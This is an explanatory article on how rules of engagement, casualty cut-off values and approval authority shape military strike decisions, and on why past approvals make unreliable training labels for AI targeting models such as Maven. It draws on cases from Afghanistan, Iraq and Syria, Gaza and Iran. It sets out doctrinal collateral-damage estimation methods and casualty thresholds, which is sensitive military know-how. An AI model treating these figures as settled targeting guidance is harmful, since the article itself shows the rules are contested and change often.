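# How Rules of Engagement Enter Targeting Models Through Their Training Labels

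## How strikes are approved and how approvals could become training data

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where, against whom and how a military force may use violence in a particular operation. Nearly every modern military issues them, and governments and commanders revise them as policies and wars change. An officer who approves or refuses a strike applies the rules in force that day.

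Armed forces also use AI in targeting, the work of finding, checking and ranking things to attack. Many AI models learn by copying recorded human judgements. Developers could train a model on past strike decisions, and it would then reproduce both the officers' skill and the rules of engagement they followed, including rules that commanders have since withdrawn.

Maven Smart System has the fullest public documentation of the systems now in use. This US military platform, built on software from the data company Palantir, gathers intelligence feeds onto one map where staff can pick targets and assign weapons. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps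 makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### Where the rules come from

American rules start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a general document signed by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The military first published it in 1994 and last revised it in 2005, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, a Just Security essay critical of the defence secretary's attacks on such rules. The standing rules cover self-defence, define terms such as "hostile intent", and explain how commanders request extra permissions.

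A four-star commander then approves and issues rules for a specific operation, as a classified appendix to the operations order. Military lawyers and operations planners draft the appendix, often with weapons and civil affairs specialists. Each headquarters below adds detail. Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer whom the essay quotes, counted as many as nine levels of these additions. A soldier at the lowest level may get a pocket-sized card. Each set of rules has to stay within the limits of the set above it, so a subordinate commander can tighten the rules on his own authority but has to ask before loosening them.

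Some guidance on the use of force is issued under names other than "rules of engagement". A Just Security article by writers who had served in military operations describes tactical directives, in which a commander explains how he wants subordinates to use force. It also describes targeting directives that set very detailed limits, such as allowing only a few seconds between bombs that hit neighbouring buildings, so that rescuers do not run into the second explosion. All of these documents change what officers approve, so their names hardly matter to anyone who later uses the approvals as data.

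Rules of engagement reflect national policy, the operation itself, and the law of armed conflict. A government fighting insurgents among civilians, with the host country's consent, may want restraint and may limit certain munitions. In a war against a major power, the same government may let junior commanders use those munitions without asking. The rules also depend on the operation, including how the enemy behaves and which armed groups the command has declared hostile. The law of armed conflict sets minimum restrictions that no policy or battlefield condition entitles a commander to violate.

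Rules of engagement are usually stricter than the law requires. If fighters are illegally using a mosque, for example, the law may permit an attack while the rules allow force only in self-defence. Two officers can therefore apply the same law to the same facts, months apart, and decide differently because the policy changed in between. A policy period is a stretch of time during which one set of rules and guidance stays in force.

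### One deliberate strike

Staff plan a deliberate strike in advance, unlike a strike on a fleeting target or in support of troops under fire. Suppose analysts believe that a house is an enemy command post and that a family lives next door. The case and its numbers are hypothetical, but the procedure is American and mostly follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US commands.

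An analyst first nominates the house as a target, giving its location, its function and the reason for attacking it. The staff then establish positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the house is a lawful military objective. If nobody is observing the building, the rules may require two forms of verification, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting there. The Joint Chiefs note, from operational feedback, that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

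Staff also check two lists. The no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The restricted target list contains lawful targets that commanders may attack only under certain conditions, such as a bridge that friendly forces will need later.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. US analysts work through up to five levels. At each level, they draw a radius around the aimpoint corresponding to a set risk from the weapon and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If they find any, the estimate is "high" and they move to the next level, which adds restrictions on how the force may deliver the weapon.

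- At levels 1 to 3 the radius marks where a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds.
- At level 4 the concern shifts to buildings, with a threshold of less than 1 percent structural damage from blast. The weapon has to detonate inside the target or below ground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments.
- At level 5 civilian objects remain within range after all this, and the analyst estimates casualties.

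For the level 5 estimate, the analyst starts with the number of people probably in the nearby buildings, given the building type and time of day, and replaces that number if better intelligence is available. The analyst then multiplies it by a casualty factor of either 1.0 or 0.25, the fraction of those people likely to become casualties. If the tables imply 12 people in the neighbouring house and the lower factor applies, the estimate is 12 × 0.25 = 3 casualties.

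The Joint Chiefs warn commanders against treating such a figure as ground truth. The method assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it leaves out secondary explosions and unpredictable passers-by. They also call estimates "perishable", meaning that a figure for the family's house at midnight may be wrong by morning.

A military lawyer then advises on whether the strike is lawful. The attacker must have taken feasible precautions, including choosing a weapon and timing that reduce civilian harm. The strike must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. This requires comparing forecasts of two unlike things. A Just Security article that defends the American system calls the judgement "highly subjective".

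The officer with approval authority for this kind of strike makes the decision. Besides the estimate, the Joint Chiefs list the operation's objectives, the rules of engagement, the risk to friendly forces and strategic risk as inputs, and say that any of these may outweigh the estimate. The officer can approve the strike, refuse it, send it back for a different weapon or time, or pass it up the chain of command.

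Analysts keep the assumptions behind the estimate in an electronic target folder. A developer who joined these folders to a log of decisions would have a description of each proposed strike and a human's decision to approve or refuse it. That recorded decision becomes an approval label when a model is trained to reproduce it. Faster strikes leave less documentation. Aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a "field" estimate, typically spoken, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a degraded form of the method and want documented afterwards.

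### The casualty cut-off value

The casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority for approval. The Joint Chiefs' definition refers to casualties, which include the injured, but public discussion mostly counts deaths. Under the 2015 instruction, a combatant command must forward a target to the defence secretary or the president if its estimate exceeds the value, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision differently. The president or the defence secretary sets the value for each operation. If neither does, the combatant commander may set one, within the law and any other national guidance.

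The cut-off value determines who decides on a strike. People often mistake it for a ban or a quota of permitted deaths, but a strike above the value can still go ahead if the higher authority approves it, and a strike below it can still be unlawful, because an attack on a minor target may be disproportionate at an expected toll of one. If the estimate for the house is three deaths, the analyst reports "5-Low" under a cut-off value of five, and the decision can stay at the command. Under a value of one, he reports "5-High" for the same house, bomb and family, and the decision goes to Washington.

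Lower thresholds can divide approval authority among lower levels of command. In an example from a Just Security article, a strike with two expected deaths needs approval from a one-star general, when a targeting team could otherwise have approved it. According to the same article, US doctrine has dropped the term "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value", but approval authority still depends on tolerance levels for civilian casualties. Some policies come close to prohibiting strikes that are expected to cause civilian casualties. In 2013, the Obama administration required "near certainty" of no civilian casualties for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities.

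A headquarters that refers a proposed strike to a higher command has neither approved nor refused it, so a yes-or-no label doesn't fit. Whoever builds the dataset has to code the referral as a refusal, trace the eventual decision or leave the case out, and each choice would teach a model something different about the same strike.

### How a model learns from labels

In supervised learning, developers train a model on many examples, each with inputs and a label. Here the inputs might be the type of target, the weapon, the hour and the collateral damage estimate, and the label would be 1 for "approved" and 0 for "refused". The model turns the inputs into a score *s* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty, commonly −log *s* for every approved case and −log(1 − *s*) for every refused one. That penalty is smallest when the score equals the share of approvals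 among cases with the same inputs. If officers approved 70 out of 100 such proposals, the best score for the next one is 0.7. Developers then choose a decision cut-off, say 0.5, and the software recommends whatever scores above it. (This cut-off is a software setting, separate from the casualty cut-off value.) The calculation includes an officer's reasons, or the order he was following that day, only if somebody recorded them among the inputs.

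### Four kinds of targeting model

Militaries use several models for targeting, and the whole is usually called a decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes such a system as software that uses a variety of AI tools to ingest, generate, share and act upon information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that the algorithms are "chained together", each feeding the next. How much the rules of engagement influence each model depends on what its training labels mean.

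Labels for **object detectors** describe what a picture contains. Developers trained Maven's first detectors for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, as recounted in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. These labels mostly do not depend on the rules of engagement, because a truck is still a truck after a commander tightens the rules. The exceptions are categories that include a legal or political judgement. The label "hostile vehicle", for example, depends partly on which groups the command has declared hostile.

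**Models that nominate targets** propose people or places to attack, and their labels might mark past confirmed targets or known members of an armed group. In the best-known case, a Washington Post investigation cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* found that Israeli forces used AI tools to generate targets in Gaza after they had exhausted a list compiled over years. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision. These labels depend partly on the rules of engagement, to a degree that varies by label. "Member of group X" is an intelligence judgement that could still hold after the rules change, while "on the approved target list" reflects the rules in force when the list was made.

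**Models that predict approval** use the officer's decision as the label, so they depend entirely on the rules. If a commander lowers the casualty cut-off value, the correct label changes for a whole class of proposals, even though the targets are the same. The algorithm in Maven that proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a strike is a different kind of model. According to CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare those options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which concern the means of attack and not whether the strike is permitted.

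**Language models used in planning** are first trained on very large amounts of general text and then adjusted, usually with human ratings of their answers. In Maven, they answer questions about documents that users upload and help staff draft courses of action. The rules of engagement reach such a model mainly as text that users supply. An outdated order in that text can lead to an outdated answer, and replacing the order fixes much of the problem. If a developer also trained the model on old strike proposals and their outcomes, the model would depend on the old rules in the same way as one trained to predict approval.

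A model of approvals uses a detector's output as one of its inputs, so the detector's misses would affect the model's results even if the rule it applied were fully up to date.

### Whether operators' decisions train fielded systems

Public accounts of Maven from 2024 to 2026 often describe people confirming or rejecting the software's output. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a brief of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. A message went to a rocket launcher only after soldiers had confirmed the choice. CSIS describes analysts who review and validate the labels that detectors produce. In Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, targeting staff confirm or reject the software's detections of civilians near a target, and confirmed detections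 can go into the check for collateral concerns. Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen.

In the only account that links a click to retraining, an official named Floyd told C4ISRNET about a button marked "train AI" in an analyst's interface. If the software mistakes a palm tree for a person, the analyst presses the button and the system captures the video frames before and after that moment. A team relabels the frames and sends them to the developer, who retrains the detector and redeploys it. The correction concerns what was in the picture, and nobody in this process assesses whether a strike was permissible.

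Operators' corrections have trained object detectors, but none of these accounts shows that developers have trained any part of Maven on officers' decisions to approve or refuse strikes. The "accept" clicks that Manson describes may not be used for training at all. The accounts are also only weak evidence that such training has never happened, because much of the program is classified and outsiders would have no obvious way of knowing.

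The technical obstacle is small, which is the main reason to take the possibility seriously. CSIS describes a user who selects a detected target, compares strike options, orders the strike and watches its effects without leaving the platform. Such a system could store the inputs and the human decision together, and the "train AI" button shows that a military programme has already built a route from an operator's screen back to a developer. Sending approvals along such a route would depend more on policy and data handling than on engineering. Claims about Israeli and Ukrainian systems would need separate evidence, because Maven's training does not show what their developers did.

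## Documented changes in the rules: Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, Gaza, Iran

A developer training a model on strike approvals would need a great many of them and would probably have to collect them over months or years. Commanders in recent wars have often changed the rules of engagement within much shorter periods. The Israeli military, for example, changed its rules for Gaza three times in four days.

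Militaries classify their rules of engagement, so the public history relies on unclassified extracts, testimony, leaked orders and interviews. An order with a date and a number is good evidence that a rule changed. A minister's speech is much weaker evidence because it can come before an order, exaggerate it or never lead to one.

### Afghanistan: tighter rules from 2009

On 4 May 2009, aircraft supporting coalition and Afghan troops in a firefight in Farah province killed many civilians. On 2 July General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), released a tactical directive that restricted air support near homes. Garamone (2009) described its main provisions in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, written for the US military's press service. Commanders could bomb residential compounds only under very limited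 conditions, and troops could break contact and wait out Taliban fighters who took cover in one. Commanders could still protect troops in direct combat. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), the directive aimed to reserve close air support for forces in imminent danger of being overrun.

Officials told Garamone that the directive did not depart from past practice but was much clearer than earlier guidance about air support. The UN mission's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces, 28 percent fewer than in 2008, which suggests that practice did change. Aerial attacks accounted for 359 of the deaths. The mission, UNAMA, credited the decline to the directive, along with a change of command and clearer command structures.

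The directive was in force for only half of that year, so the annual figure cannot isolate its effect. The war was also becoming deadlier, with total civilian deaths rising 14 percent, from 2,118 to 2,412, according to IRIN's *Afghanistan* (2010), a news report on the same UN count. Deaths that UNAMA did not attribute to government or international forces therefore rose by about 40 percent.

McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, issued a revised directive in August 2010. ISAF published only the unclassified portions, in *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010). Subordinate commanders can usually tighten such guidance themselves, but one of the refinements ISAF listed required them to get Petraeus's approval first. He probably added this requirement because some units had been applying stricter rules than ISAF's, so approvals from before August 2010 may reflect a local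 commander's rules as well as McChrystal's.

Petraeus updated the directive again in July 2011, and General John Allen replaced that version in November, according to ISAF (2011). ISAF had worked under four versions in less than two and a half years. Bagshaw lists what successive commanders ordered between 2007 and 2011 in *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, a UN compilation. Troops had to presume every Afghan was a civilian until it became apparent otherwise. The commander approving a strike had to determine that no civilians were present. A commander who lacked the information to assess the risk to civilians had to refuse the strike, except under certain conditions when ISAF or Afghan forces were in danger.

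### Afghanistan: looser rules from 2017

Under the Obama administration's later rules, US forces could strike the Taliban if they were shooting at or otherwise threatening American or Afghan forces. Commanders also applied a proximity requirement, which tied strikes to the enemy's distance from Afghan troops or the special forces that Americans advised. Defence secretary Jim Mattis described the effect in testimony quoted by Just Security: "we have to basically be in contact with that enemy".

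President Trump promised on 21 August 2017 to lift restrictions and expand authorities, according to Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017). On 3 October, Mattis told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the proximity requirement was gone. Aircraft could now seek out Taliban fighters simply because they belonged to the group. Mattis was also placing advisers with lower-level Afghan units, which he said had been unable to get swift access to NATO air support. That would let more units ask for strikes, so the number of proposals could rise even if officers judged each one as before.

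Three days after the testimony, The New York Times' *Mattis Discloses Part of Afghanistan Battle Plan* (2017) reported that commanders had not yet issued the changes as orders. An American official in Afghanistan said that General John Nicholson, the top US commander there, had requested the new rules and that they would probably take effect soon. Pentagon officials did not deny the delay. A developer who started a new policy period on the date of the testimony would have included some decisions made under the old rule.

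Strike counts also don't reliably show when the rules changed. Mattis told the senators that US forces had already carried out more airstrikes in 2017 than in any year since 2012. If the Times was right about when the orders were given, that increase came before them and must have had other causes.

Civilian casualties from airstrikes rose over the next two years, reaching a record in 2018, according to Clark's analysis of UN data, *Record Numbers of Civilian Casualties Overall, from Suicide Attacks and Air Strikes*. Alabama Public Radio (2020), citing UN findings, reported that airstrikes killed or injured more than 1,000 civilians in 2019, a new record, and that most of these casualties were attributable to international forces. US aircraft dropped 948 munitions in September 2019, the most in a month since 2010, according to UNAMA's *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians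 in Armed Conflict* for that year. Looser rules probably contributed to the rise in casualties, but the Afghan Air Force was also flying more sorties, including at night.

UNAMA and the Pentagon disagreed about the law as well as the policy. UNAMA documented civilian casualties from strikes on people who processed illicit drugs, drove taxis for Taliban fighters or collected religious donations. According to UNAMA, the Pentagon's law of war manual permits such strikes. UNAMA regards these people as protected civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The legal floor, the minimum that no rules of engagement may loosen, can therefore differ between forces.

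### Iraq and Syria: the rise and removal of the cut-off value

The US military adopted numerical limits on civilian casualties after a lawyer blocked a strike. On 7 October 2001, an armed Predator drone found a man whom officers had identified as the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, according to Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell. A military lawyer at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, refused the shot because four people around the man might have been civilians, and he drove away. Gersten told the trade publication Defense Daily that Central Command held a conference some months later to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and four civilians were present, a commander could strike without further argument from the lawyers. On this account, the limits were meant partly to speed up approvals, though they are now usually described as a restraint.

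The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003, and BuzzFeed News gives the same figure in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. The published values for later years conflict:

| War and period | Value, according to Military Times | Value, according to BuzzFeed News |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from the 2007 surge | As high as 26 for some targets | 6 after the surge |
| Afghanistan, 2010 surge | 9 | As low as 1 |

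Military Times relied on a recently retired officer, and BuzzFeed News relied partly on documents released by WikiLeaks. Both sets of numbers could be right, because the value also depended on the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. A single published figure for a war may be a ceiling, a default or the value for one class of target.

The US-led campaign against Islamic State began in August 2014 with a non-combatant casualty value of zero for most targets. Commanders had identified seven buildings that the group used as headquarters in Raqqa, Syria, but put them off limits because civilians were too close. After a strike on a checkpoint at Hatra, Iraq, killed four civilians in March 2015, US investigators recorded the value that applied as zero and found that the strike had violated it.

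Defense Daily reports that commanders relaxed this rule at the end of 2016, but Military Times reported in spring 2016 that the change had already begun. Six defence officials told Military Times that since autumn 2015 the Pentagon had let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the commander of the campaign, approve some strikes that Central Command had previously decided. In several areas he could accept up to 10 civilian casualties. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

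The two accounts are consistent if the written default stayed at zero for most targets while officers approved a growing number of exceptions. In that case, MacFarland's authority would have covered particular places from late 2015, and the default for most targets would have changed about a year later. This is an inference, because neither publication had an order to quote, but Gersten's recollections support it. He said that superiors in 2015 and 2016 never turned down his requests to exceed the value.

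The bombing grew after the autumn of 2015. The coalition dropped 3,227 bombs in November, a monthly record and more than twice the total for November 2014. In March 2016 it dropped 1,982, up 18 percent on a year earlier. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, had announced a new strategy in October 2015 that included a push to recapture Ramadi and more pressure on Raqqa, and MacFarland was attacking the group's oil and cash. With both under way, more bombs would have fallen even under the old limit.

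The civilian toll is harder to trace. By the spring of 2016 the military had acknowledged killing or wounding 26 civilians with more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior official told Military Times that the true figure was almost certainly higher. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily that strong evidence showed civilians fared better under lower cut-off values, and cited the battle of Mosul as a place where harm had got out of control. The deadliest strike that Defense Daily describes there killed more than 100 people in March 2017, after explosives planted by Islamic State went off. It is a weak test of his claim because US investigators found that the approving general did not know the civilians were there, so no cut-off value would have sent the proposal to a higher authority.

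The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that officials had removed them from doctrine because they found them neither effective nor useful. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage that replaced the 2015 version left them out. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected to the removal, saying that a number had forced planners to discuss how much civilian harm they would accept before a campaign began. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, by contrast, argued that the earlier cut-off of zero far exceeded what the law required, prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

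Riskier strikes still go to more senior officers for approval, but the records are harder to interpret without a published numerical threshold. A developer could compare a pre-2018 estimate with the threshold, but for later cases might find only the rank of the officer who approved the strike.

### Gaza: five changes in four months

The fullest account of Israel's rules is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped vet, approve or strike targets, and verified the orders with officers who knew their content.

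| Date | Rule | Who could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2023 | Often no expected civilian deaths; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more | Typically senior command |
| 7 October, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters | Mid-ranking officers, except near sensitive sites such as schools |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together could endanger up to 500 civilians a day | Mid-ranking officers, within the daily total |
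| 10 October | No daily limit | Mid-ranking officers |
| 5 November | More than 10 civilians at risk required special permission if the target was a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to troops | Mid-ranking officers up to 10 |
| Late January 2024 | More than 10 required special permission for nearly all targets except the most senior Hamas commanders | Mid-ranking officers for most strikes up to 10 |

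Before the war, officers would almost certainly have refused to strike a low-ranking fighter at home, where he posed no immediate threat to troops, if they expected the strike to kill 15 civilians. On 20 October 2023 a mid-ranking officer could approve such a strike himself, but on 20 November he needed special permission.

The order of 7 October also made warning shots, known as roof knocks, optional, and officers said they rarely used them after that. Kingsley compares two attempts to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the military first telephoned neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before striking a house he was visiting, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

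Some officers were less strict in practice than the written order required. A dozen officers recalled that some of those involved became less strict about military protocol after the Hamas attack, while other commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Senior commanders, sometimes with political leaders, also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that each endangered more than 100 civilians, far above the ordinary limit of 20. Two proposals with the same estimate of civilians at risk could therefore get different answers in the same week, depending on the target or the officer on duty.

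Israeli forces fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the next eight months combined. The monthly average number of munitions fired fell from nearly 15,000 in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 between February and May 2024. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, counted more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere.

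These totals do not show how much of the harm came from the limit of 20, because the military had also widened the list of people and places it would attack and was striking targets very quickly. It began to conserve ammunition in November, which would have reduced the bombing even if the rules had stayed the same.

The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnel network. Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims* relays a further reason from a senior officer, who said the military moved approval authority down from senior command because it believed it had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly. Both sides accept that the rules changed, and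 they disagree mainly about whether the new rules were lawful and wise.

Israeli officials called the daily figure of 500 a precaution that capped the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill.

Most of the detail still depends on one newspaper's confidential sources. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* attributes the findings to the Times, so it adds no independent confirmation. The military has admitted that it changed the rules but has not confirmed every number in the table.

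### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Soon after becoming defence secretary in 2025, Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased restrictions on airstrikes and on the deployment of special forces, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US* (2026). The first large campaign afterwards was against the Houthis, an Iranian-aligned group in Yemen, in the spring of 2025. General Alex Grynkewich, then the Joint Staff's director for operations, said that US forces could hit a much broader set of targets than under the previous administration, and that the president had delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander, which let forces strike faster. Grynkewich gave no casualty threshold, but his account is good evidence that the rules changed because he named who had received authority.

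Hegseth's statements are less precise. On 2 March 2026, days into the war with Iran, he said that US forces were fighting with "no stupid rules of engagement". Taken literally this was untrue, since at another briefing that week he called the rules "bold, precise and designed to unleash American power". Savage's New York Times article *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* reports that he also said he and the president had personally granted "maximum authorities". That phrase could describe a real delegation like the one in Yemen or be a boast about the existing rules, and nobody outside the chain of command can tell which without the classified text.

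The change may have concerned the evidence needed to identify a target more than the number of civilian deaths expected. Savage notes that policymakers may require stricter identification of a target than the law does. Commanders who dropped the stricter standard could approve a target on thinner evidence even if they accepted no more civilian deaths per strike. This possibility came up after a strike, probably American, destroyed a school in Minab. Hegseth then stopped mentioning looser rules and praised US precautions instead.

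Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Hegseth had also replaced the top military lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the teams meant to limit harm to civilians. These staffing changes could affect which strikes officers approve even if the rules of engagement stay the same. An officer who gets different legal advice, or no analysis of who lives near a target, may approve a strike that he would have refused a year earlier.

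On 26 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, sent his forces a memo telling them to distinguish between fighters and civilians in every target nomination and strike, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). The published passages set no numerical limit and do not change who can approve strikes. A Central Command spokesman called the memo a "general reminder to the force", one of many. It restates a duty that already applied, so it is poor evidence of a new policy period. Some officers may still have become more cautious after reading it. This could have affected later decisions, because US and Iranian forces continued to exchange sporadic fire after the ceasefire of early April.

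### Different rules at the same moment

Even a complete list of dated orders would not identify the rule behind every decision, because partners in one war can work under different rules. Senior Royal Air Force officers said that ISAF's tightening of its rules in July 2009 had brought the coalition into line with strict procedures long established in British forces (AIN, *ISAF adopts UK air rules*, 2009). Before then, a British and an American officer could have judged the same compound differently on the same day, and both could have been correct under their own rules.

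The rules can also differ within one country's forces. BuzzFeed News reported that in the campaign against Islamic State, US special operations, other US strikes and coalition strikes could each have different cut-off values, as could individual operations within each category. In Afghanistan in 2017, US forces already had looser rules against Islamic State in the east of the country than against the Taliban. Whether they were permitted to target a fighter who was not threatening anyone could depend on which armed group he belonged to.

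During the fighting in Ramadi, parts of the city had values of 10 or more. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and permission to strike it could last only hours. To tell which rule an officer there had applied, a developer would need the location, the hour, the force carrying out the strike and the group it was fighting, as well as the date and the collateral damage estimate.

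## What a single approval or refusal records

Even if a developer knew the exact rule behind every decision, each entry in the log would still reduce several judgements to a yes or a no. If an officer approves a strike on the house from the earlier example, a suspected command post with a family next door, the log records only a 1. By approving the strike, he accepts that analysts have found the right building, that the law allows an attack on it and that the rules of engagement permit it. He also accepts that the likely harm next door is tolerable, that the attack is worth making, that the decision is his to make and that a suitable weapon is available.

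### The findings inside an approval

Different people reach these findings at different times. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) lists six phases of targeting from US and NATO doctrine. Staff vet and validate a target in the second phase and compare weapons in the third, and the decision comes in the fourth.

| Finding | Question about the house | What can put the answer out of date |
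|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the building that the intelligence describes? | New imagery or a better source |
| Military status | Is it a lawful military objective? | The fighters leave |
| Expected civilian harm | How many neighbours would the strike probably kill or injure? | The hour, the weapon, a family moving in |
| Military value | What would destroying it achieve? | The course of the campaign |
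| Permission | Do the rules in force allow the strike? | A new order |
| Authority | May this officer decide? | A new delegation or cut-off value |
| Weapon | Is a suitable munition available and worth using here? | Stocks and aircraft positions |

When a commander revises the rules, the answers about permission and authority change at once. The answers about identity and status can change too, because the rules may set how much evidence an officer needs. The remaining answers depend mostly on the enemy, the people living nearby and the supply of bombs.

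Findings on proportionality, permission and the officer's authority all depend on the harm estimate. In the Mosul strike of March 2017, that estimate was wrong. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the US investigating officer concluded that the approving general would have refused the strike if he had known how many civilians were inside, according to Defense Daily. The approval accurately recorded the general's decision, but it is a very poor guide to what he would have accepted.

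If the data omits the weapon, the same target can receive contradictory labels. David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the cut-off of zero, told Defense Daily that Iraqi forces once placed anti-aircraft missile systems beside mosques, so he had his aircraft load 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive. An officer might refuse a strike on such a launcher with an ordinary bomb and approve one with a concrete bomb an hour later.

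Vestner argues that AI will push the law of targeting towards more objective standards, because software needs precise parameters where the law gives a "reasonable commander" a margin of judgement. Past approvals would be a poor source of those parameters. A developer might work out how many expected deaths officers accepted for a command post and treat that number as the point where harm becomes excessive. But the number would reflect whatever cut-off value and delegations applied to the officers, as well as their views of proportionality.

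### What a refusal can mean

It is harder to infer the findings from a refusal than from an approval. If each of the seven findings were a simple yes or no, they could combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. An approval requires seven yeses, so a refusal could come from any of the other 127 combinations. An officer may also stop at the first problem and leave the rest of the file incomplete.

The reason matters most when the rules change. The table lists several possible reasons for refusing the strike on the house and what should happen to each refusal if commanders later loosen the rules.

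| Reason for refusing | After commanders loosen the rules |
|---|---|
| Unlawful, because the harm next door would be excessive | Still a refusal |
| Unproven, because nobody can confirm that the command post is there | Still a refusal, unless the new rules accept thinner evidence and the law allows it |
| Lawful but barred by policy | Probably an approval |
| Above this officer's authority | A decision he can now make himself, if the new limit is high enough |
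| Not worth the munition | Unchanged, because it depends on stocks and priorities |

Suppose a log holds 100 refusals, of which officers issued 20 on legal grounds, 50 because of policy and 30 to save munitions. If the policy loosens and the log gives no reasons, the developer can't tell these refusals apart. Keeping all 100 leaves 50 outdated labels in the data. Discarding all 100 removes the 20 that show the legal limits, which are the most important ones for training the model after the policy loosens.

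The reason for a refusal can be hard to recover afterwards, even with a witness. In Peter Gersten's account of the refused strike on Mullah Omar in 2001, the only dispute was over the four people around Omar. Gersten insisted that they were bodyguards, and the Central Command lawyer replied that Gersten could not prove it. On this account, "unproven" describes the refusal better than "unlawful" or "disproportionate", though someone who saw only the outcome might choose either of those labels. The lawyer might describe it differently.

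### The same strike under two rules

In a hypothetical case from the summer of 2015, an officer in Iraq turns down a proposal with eight expected civilian deaths because the threshold for most targets was then zero. In early 2016 another officer receives an identical proposal in an area where General MacFarland can accept up to 10 civilian casualties, and the command approves it. Both officers judged the target, the harm and the law in the same way and followed their orders, so their labels contradict each other only if the data omits the threshold that applied to each proposal.

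Sources differ on whether permission or authority had changed. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes an increased tolerance for civilian casualties, which is a change in permission. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CENTCOM Releases Updated Civilian Casualty Numbers*, coalition spokesman Colonel Steve Warren described a change in authority, in which commanders on the ground would now decide on strikes that might cause civilian casualties, instead of a commander in Tampa. If only the authority changed, the same strikes might have gone ahead before and after, but with a different commander approving them and less delay. A developer could test this by comparing the final outcomes of proposals in the two periods, but only if the log recorded Tampa's decision on each proposal sent there.

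The term "non-combatant value" is ambiguous. Military Times uses it to describe the target, so zero means that a strike would put no civilians at risk. Defense Daily uses it for the cut-off value. A database column with that heading could hold either quantity, and a model that confused the two would treat a tight limit as a sign of low risk to civilians.

### Requests that superiors always granted

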